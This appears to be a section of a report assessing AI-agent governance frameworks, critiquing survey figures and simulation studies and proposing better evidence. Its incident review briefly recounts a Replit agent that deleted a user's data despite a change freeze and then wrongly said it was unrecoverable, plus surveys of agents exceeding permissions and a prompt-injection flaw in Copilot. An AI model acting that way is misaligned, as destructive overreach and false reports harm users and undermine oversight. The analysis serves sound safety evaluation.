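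After the repair, the agent should restart with less autonomy. For example, for a fortnight it could prepare refunds for staff to pay, while engineers update the standard tests to include the emails that misled it. If the fault was in a shared payment tool, the insurer should also check every other agent that uses the tool before closing the incident.

### Keeping up with new models

An annual review is too slow for an agent whose model changes several times a year. *Recursive Governance* takes the strictest approach and requires the organisation to suspend and retest an agent as soon as a new model version arrives, with no exceptions in the top two risk tiers. This is because the scheme's monitoring compares the agent's behaviour with a baseline from the old model, which may mean little for the new one. Hsu and colleagues also suspend an agent's reliability profile until the agent passes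 a retest, and in their two worked examples a profile lasts at most one month. They leave open which changes need a full evaluation and which need only limited retesting.

Reviewing everything this often would be expensive. Suppose the insurer has 40 agents and a full review takes 30 hours of staff time.

| Schedule | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|
| Full review of all 40 agents once a year | 1,200 |
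| Full review of all 40 agents every month | 14,400 |
| Monthly full review of the five riskiest, with a yearly full review and four two-hour checks for the other 35 | 3,130 |

The second schedule would occupy eight or nine full-time employees, and the third fewer than two. Too many reviews can also make the agents less safe. Reviewers who see the same agent every month may start to skim, as developers do with approval prompts, and teams may put off a useful security fix to avoid another review. The third schedule is the most sensible, as long as a significant change still triggers a review between the fixed dates.

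Suspending an agent for every new model is also costly, because staff have to take over its work. The insurer can usually avoid this by keeping the old version in use while engineers test the new one, then trying the new version on a small share of refunds. This works only if the supplier lets customers choose a version and gives notice before withdrawing one, so the insurer should ask for both in the contract. If the supplier has already switched the model, the agent should only prepare refunds, and staff should pay them, until the agent passes the tests again.

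## How ready organisations are, and whether the frameworks reduce harm

The insurer can measure its readiness by testing its controls. Most published figures on the readiness of organisations in general come from surveys in which managers describe their own companies. There is less evidence that readiness frameworks prevent harm, and so far it comes mainly from computer simulations.

### Where the survey figures come from

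Three figures about agents are often quoted. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 21% of companies have mature governance for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 47% have had a security incident involving an agent (*Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*, 2026) and that 84% could not pass an audit of their agents' behaviour (*Securing Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026). Microsoft's *The Agent Readiness Framework*, a guide that accompanies the company's questionnaire, reports that better-prepared companies scale AI and agents 2.5 times as fast.

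| Figure | What respondents reported | Who answered | When, in 2025 | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | They have a mature model for governing autonomous agents | 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries | August to September | Deloitte, a consultancy |
| 47% | They had a security incident involving an agent in the past year | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November | Zenity, which sells security software for agents |
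| 84% | They doubted they could pass an audit of agent behaviour or access | 285 IT and security professionals | September to October | Strata, which sells identity software |
| 2.5 times | Companies that rated themselves readier also said they scaled faster | 500 decision-makers in 13 countries | September | Microsoft, which sells tools for building agents |

All four surveys took place before OWASP and IMDA published their guidance on AI agents, so they cannot show what organisations did in response to it.

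Deloitte prints the survey question under most of its charts but not beside the 21%, and respondents may have understood "mature" very differently. The figure also covers companies with little to govern, since only 23% of respondents said their company used agents at least moderately. A company with no agents and no rules for them is in no danger yet, but it would still count among the 79%.

The 47% depends on what respondents regarded as an incident, which may have ranged from a stolen customer database to an agent that tried to open the wrong folder. A few days after publishing that figure, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published another survey in which 65% reported an agent-related incident in the past year. The second survey had 418 respondents and a different sponsor, Token Security (Salivio, 2026, *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*). With samples of this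 size, chance would move each figure by about five percentage points, which is too little to explain a gap of 18. The two surveys must have differed in their questions, respondents or timing.

Accounts of a single survey can also differ. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which announces a survey sponsored by Zenity, reports that 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their permissions. In the same announcement, Zenity's chief executive says such violations are routine for nine in ten. He seems to have counted everyone except the 8% who answered "never", which may include people who said "rarely" or "don't know".

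The 84% figure has changed the most as others have repeated it. It is the share of respondents who doubted they could pass an audit, not the share who would fail one. Strata says fewer than half felt "somewhat confident" of passing. If the 84% includes those people, the share with stronger doubts could be as low as about 35%. Only 40% of the organisations had agents in production, so many respondents were guessing about an audit of agents they did not yet run.

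Microsoft's comparison does not measure harm. The same people reported both how ready their company was and how fast it was scaling, and someone enthusiastic about agents may well exaggerate both.

### What managers can and cannot report

Managers usually know whether their organisation has a policy or an inventory, so it is reasonable to believe the 31% in the Zenity survey who said they had formally adopted a policy on agents, and the 21% in the Strata survey who said they kept a real-time inventory. (Deloitte's 21% is a separate figure.) A further 32% in the Strata survey had records that were not real-time, and 8% had no registry at all. These answers are closer to a measure of readiness than any answers about confidence are.

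Respondents are less reliable about what they cannot see. A third survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), found that 68% could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Such organisations can hardly know how many of their incidents involved an agent. If the insurer logs every refund its payment system refuses, it will have incidents to report, while a competitor with no logs can honestly report none. A rise in reported incidents may therefore mean that monitoring has improved.

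Surveys get their most positive answers when they ask about confidence. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes a survey in which 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had only the access they needed. In a survey by the software company Box (2026), only 34% had formal standards for how agents access company data, and 39% reported comprehensive visibility of both approved and unapproved AI use. The two surveys had different respondents, so the figures don't necessarily contradict each other, but most of that confidence seems to have little basis.

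Encouragingly, many organisations already give agents less autonomy when the risk is higher. In the Token Security survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier actions, while 13% ran fully autonomous agents. Responses to problems look slow. In the Zenity survey, 58% said they took five hours or longer to detect and respond to an incident, which is long enough for a faulty refund agent to use up its daily cap.

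Together, the surveys suggest that in late 2025 most organisations lacked basic tools for governing agents, such as an up-to-date inventory. They do not establish how many had suffered serious harm.

### Twelve companies on a six-level scale

For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about their use of AI in software development. The researchers rated each company from 0 to 5 according to the most advanced practice that was part of its normal work.

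| Level | What it means | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff use AI tools that the company does not provide | 0 |
| 1 | The company provides assistants | 7 |
| 2 | Agents handle specific, limited tasks | 4 |
| 3 | Several agents share work under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a general request | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rebuild software on their own | 0 |

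The scale grades how companies use agents, not how well they govern them, so a low level can reflect good judgement. One Level 1 company let agents retrieve product information but kept them away from code for embedded devices, because reviewing and debugging that code was too difficult. A readiness assessor should give the company credit for this restriction.

Four of the companies ran experiments that went beyond their everyday practice. One, in a safety-regulated industry, built agents that broke down possible malfunctions, judged their severity and drew up a table of requirements. It could not use the agents for safety work because that work required documented limits on a tool's behaviour, and nobody could document such limits for agents whose output varied. Another company used agents to review code in its proprietary languages, which reportedly cut the time to fix a bug from days or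 weeks to hours, but it still kept wider automation out of its normal work.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues trace this gap to two problems. Agents often lack information that is scattered across departments, missing from their training data or too confidential to send to an outside model. Companies also have no automatic way to check whether the output does what was intended, because tests can show that code runs but not that it is the right code. All four Level 2 companies relied on human checks, and one required two people to evaluate each code review. These checks become harder to sustain as agents produce more work.

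The researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI, and four large companies had only one interviewee each. Still, the interviews suggest that the main obstacle at these companies was checking the agents' work rather than getting agents to do it. A questionnaire about policies and committees would probably not have revealed that.

### What Acharya's simulation can show

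Acharya's 750 simulation runs covered five levels of governance in five business scenarios, or 30 runs per combination if evenly divided. Simulated organisations at Levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents and 94.3% less agent sprawl than those at Level 1, and their rate of effective task completion was 32.6% higher.

These organisations are simulated, and the modeller chose how they differ. For example, a modeller might assume that a Level 1 organisation stops 5% of potential incidents and that one at the top levels stops 96.6%. Out of 1,000 potential incidents, 950 would then happen at Level 1 and 34 at the top levels, which is 96.4% fewer. These are not Acharya's settings, but they show how such a figure can come straight from the assumptions. It would be evidence about real companies only if someone had measured the stopping rates there.

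Acharya also reports that the differences between levels are statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001. These p-values come from a simulation, so they show only that the programmed difference is larger than the programmed randomness, not that chance is an unlikely explanation for differences between real companies. Anyone can lower them by running the program more times. The large effect sizes also depend on what was programmed.

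### The healthcare simulation

Prakash and colleagues publish their assumptions, so readers can check how far these determine the result. They simulated three hospital organisations over six months under four conditions: no governance, an agent registry alone, a light version of the NIST framework, and their own full scheme. They ran each combination of organisation and condition 1,000 times. The full scheme reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance.

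The program generated seven kinds of problem at assumed rates. For example, each agent had a base chance of 8% per month of drifting from its approved task. Prakash and colleagues also assumed detection rates of zero without governance, 25% to 50% with the light NIST version, and 78% to 92% with their own scheme. Their scheme started at 50% of its full effectiveness and reached 97% in the sixth month, averaging about 78%.

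Multiplying the assumed detection rates by that average gives 61% to 72%, nearly the same as the 62% to 74% the simulation reported after 12,000 runs. The fall in incidents is only slightly smaller. The comparison with no governance also overstates the benefit of governance, because a real hospital without a governance programme still has nurses and IT staff who notice when something goes wrong.

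Prakash and colleagues tested whether the result depended on their assumptions. When they assumed that problems were 50% more common and the number of agents grew twice as fast, the reduction in incidents at the medium-sized organisation fell only from 60% to 56%. This small change gives limited reassurance, because more frequent problems raise the number of incidents both with and without the scheme, so the percentage difference barely moves.

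The result was much more sensitive to how well the scheme worked, which nobody has measured in a real hospital. If its effectiveness stalled at around 74%, there were 0.186 incidents per agent per month instead of 0.111. Prakash and colleagues say that stalling erases about 80% of the benefit, but their own figures suggest a loss of roughly 45%, since a 60% reduction to 0.111 implies a starting rate of about 0.28.

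To reach one of their maturity levels, an organisation must meet seven thresholds, including a low incident rate. Organisations at higher levels will therefore have fewer incidents by definition. A fair test would leave incidents out of the score and then check whether the score predicted them.

The simulation included a test of this kind, with mixed results. Without governance, a rise in the share of agents with no owner tended to precede a rise in incidents at the medium-sized hospital, with a correlation of 0.60. At the largest hospital the correlation was negative, at about −0.47. Prakash and colleagues suggest that incidents there had levelled off while the number of ownerless agents kept growing. Because the correlation was positive in one simulated hospital and negative in another, the indicator needs testing in real hospitals before anyone relies on it.

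Prakash and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and describe their results as projections rather than observed performance. Their simulation is more useful as a guide to what to measure. For instance, incidents rose about 2.8-fold during simulated outages of the central control system, which suggests that a hospital should find out what happens when its own system fails.

### One small experiment with real models

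Experiments with real models are closer to practice. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson (2026) applied the same governance procedures to different models. One task was prior authorisation, in which a health insurer approves treatment in advance. The procedures raised one leading model's score on this task from 24% to 40%, but produced no net gain with another model.

Johnson used between 5 and 25 cases for each comparison. With 25 cases, the improvement would be from 6 to 10, which could easily be luck, and Johnson calls the findings exploratory. The score also measures how well the agents did the task, not how much harm they caused. The experiment still suggests that a control that helps one model may not help another.

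### Would an assessment have prevented real failures?

Real incidents can at least show whether an assessor would have asked the right question. The Replit incident of July 2025 is probably the best-known case of an agent damaging its user's data. The stated control was a freeze on changes, but this was only an instruction to the agent. The agent told the user that the deleted data could not be recovered, but it could. Replit's chief executive then promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

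The Replit case is good evidence for testing controls rather than relying on questionnaires about policies. An assessor who tried to change a record during the freeze would have found within minutes that the rule against changes was not enforced. Asking only whether the rule existed would have missed this. The case also shows a limit of any framework, because someone trying out a new product is unlikely to commission an assessment first.

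The malicious update to the email connector postmark-mcp would have been harder to catch. A company could have checked the connector carefully before its agents began using it, approved it and kept a complete record of the decision, but that check would not have caught a later update. Unless a readiness assessment covered how the company approves new versions of tools, it would have missed this weakness and could have given the company a high score only a month before the update arrived.

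EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was demonstrated but is not known to have caused any losses. A customer's assessor could hardly have found it, since the fault was in Microsoft's product. The assessor could have noticed that the assistant met all three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta". That would have been a good reason to restrict the assistant, but many useful assistants meet them too.

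All three gaps look more obvious in hindsight than they were. OWASP's list, for example, already cites the Replit deletion, so showing that the list can detect that incident proves little. A fairer test is whether assessors using only the guidance available in June 2025 would have picked out that agent from others that never caused trouble.

False alarms matter too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies will have a serious incident next year. An assessment flags 40 of those 50, but also 570 of the other 950.

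| | Companies | Serious incidents | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 610 | 40 | 6.6% |
| Not flagged | 390 | 10 | 2.6% |

The assessment would have flagged the company in 80% of the incidents, yet more than 93% of the companies it flagged would have had no serious incident. It could still be useful, because flagged companies are about two and a half times as likely to have one. Studies of failures alone cannot show this, because they leave out the companies where nothing happened.

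### What better evidence would look like

#### Comparing incident rates before and after

The most direct test is to compare the number of incidents per action before and after an organisation adopts a framework. Total incidents could mislead, since a company that doubles its agents will probably have more of them even if each agent is safer. The incident data should also come from a source that the framework does not change. If the framework improves the logs, staff will find more mistakes in them, and the framework will appear to have caused harm. For the refund agent, an auditor could check random samples of payments on the bank statements from both periods.

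Common mistakes are much easier to study than disasters. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong and the insurer hopes to halve that rate. It would need to check about 4,700 refunds in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The agent makes that many unreviewed payments in about nine days, but checking them at two minutes each would take more than 150 hours. If 5% of companies have a serious incident each year, a study would need about 900 companies in each group to detect a fall to 2.5%.

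A before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else changes at the same time, such as the model or the season. A group with many subsidiaries could instead introduce the framework in stages, draw lots for the order, and compare the subsidiaries that have it with those still waiting. Drawing lots is also fair, because a central team could rarely help every subsidiary at once and some would have to wait anyway.

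#### Fixing the scores in advance

Researchers could also score a few hundred companies, seal the scores and record incidents for a year. They should publish the scoring rules, the definition of an incident and the planned analysis before the year begins. Otherwise they could adjust the weights until the scores appeared to predict what had already happened. Naik and colleagues have set out a validation study for their scale of released agents and intend to preregister it. The organisational maturity models need a preregistered validation study too.

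To test whether a framework reduces harm, researchers have to measure harm rather than opinion. Naik and colleagues describe CLEAR, an evaluation method whose scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the views of 15 people who manage agent deployments, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. This suggests that the method captures what practitioners mean by readiness, but practitioners can share a mistaken idea of what makes an agent safe.

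A company that scores badly may fix its weaknesses during the year and so avoid the incident that the score predicted. This would make a useful assessment look inaccurate. Researchers could reduce the problem by recording every change the companies make, or by giving only a randomly chosen half of them their results straight away. The second option would also test whether learning the score helps. It would be wrong to withhold a dangerous finding, though, so assessors should tell any company about urgent problems they find there.

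#### Sharing incident reports

Published accounts of incidents are too inconsistent to support much analysis. For example, Prakash and colleagues cite a news report about a coding tool that wiped a company's database as a past case of prompt injection. The report's title matches the Replit case, in which no attacker planted instructions. A researcher who used citations like this to count incidents by cause would get the wrong totals.

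A shared incident report could be short. It should state what the agent was permitted to do, which control was supposed to stop the action, why it didn't, how someone noticed, and what the damage cost. It should also cover near misses, because they are more common and less embarrassing to disclose. Companies would probably report more if a neutral body removed their names. To calculate an incident rate, that body would also need to know roughly how many agents its members run, including those that have caused no trouble.

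#### Using insurance claims

Companies that insure AI agents may end up with the best data on whether controls reduce harm. A claim states the harm as a sum of money, and someone has investigated the loss. The application form records what the customer said about its controls before the loss, so the customer cannot revise its answers afterwards. An underwriter with enough policies could check whether customers that enforced a payment limit or practised shutting their agents down claimed less than similar customers that did not.

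Claims data omits losses that policies exclude and small ones that customers pay themselves. Either careful companies or those that expect trouble may be more likely to buy cover, so the data may not represent companies in general. Customers also have a reason to describe their controls favourably when they apply, so underwriters should test a sample of the answers. Insurers compete on their knowledge of risk, so they have little reason to publish it. A regulator or trade body could ask them to pool anonymised claims along with the application answers of every insured company, including those that never claimed.
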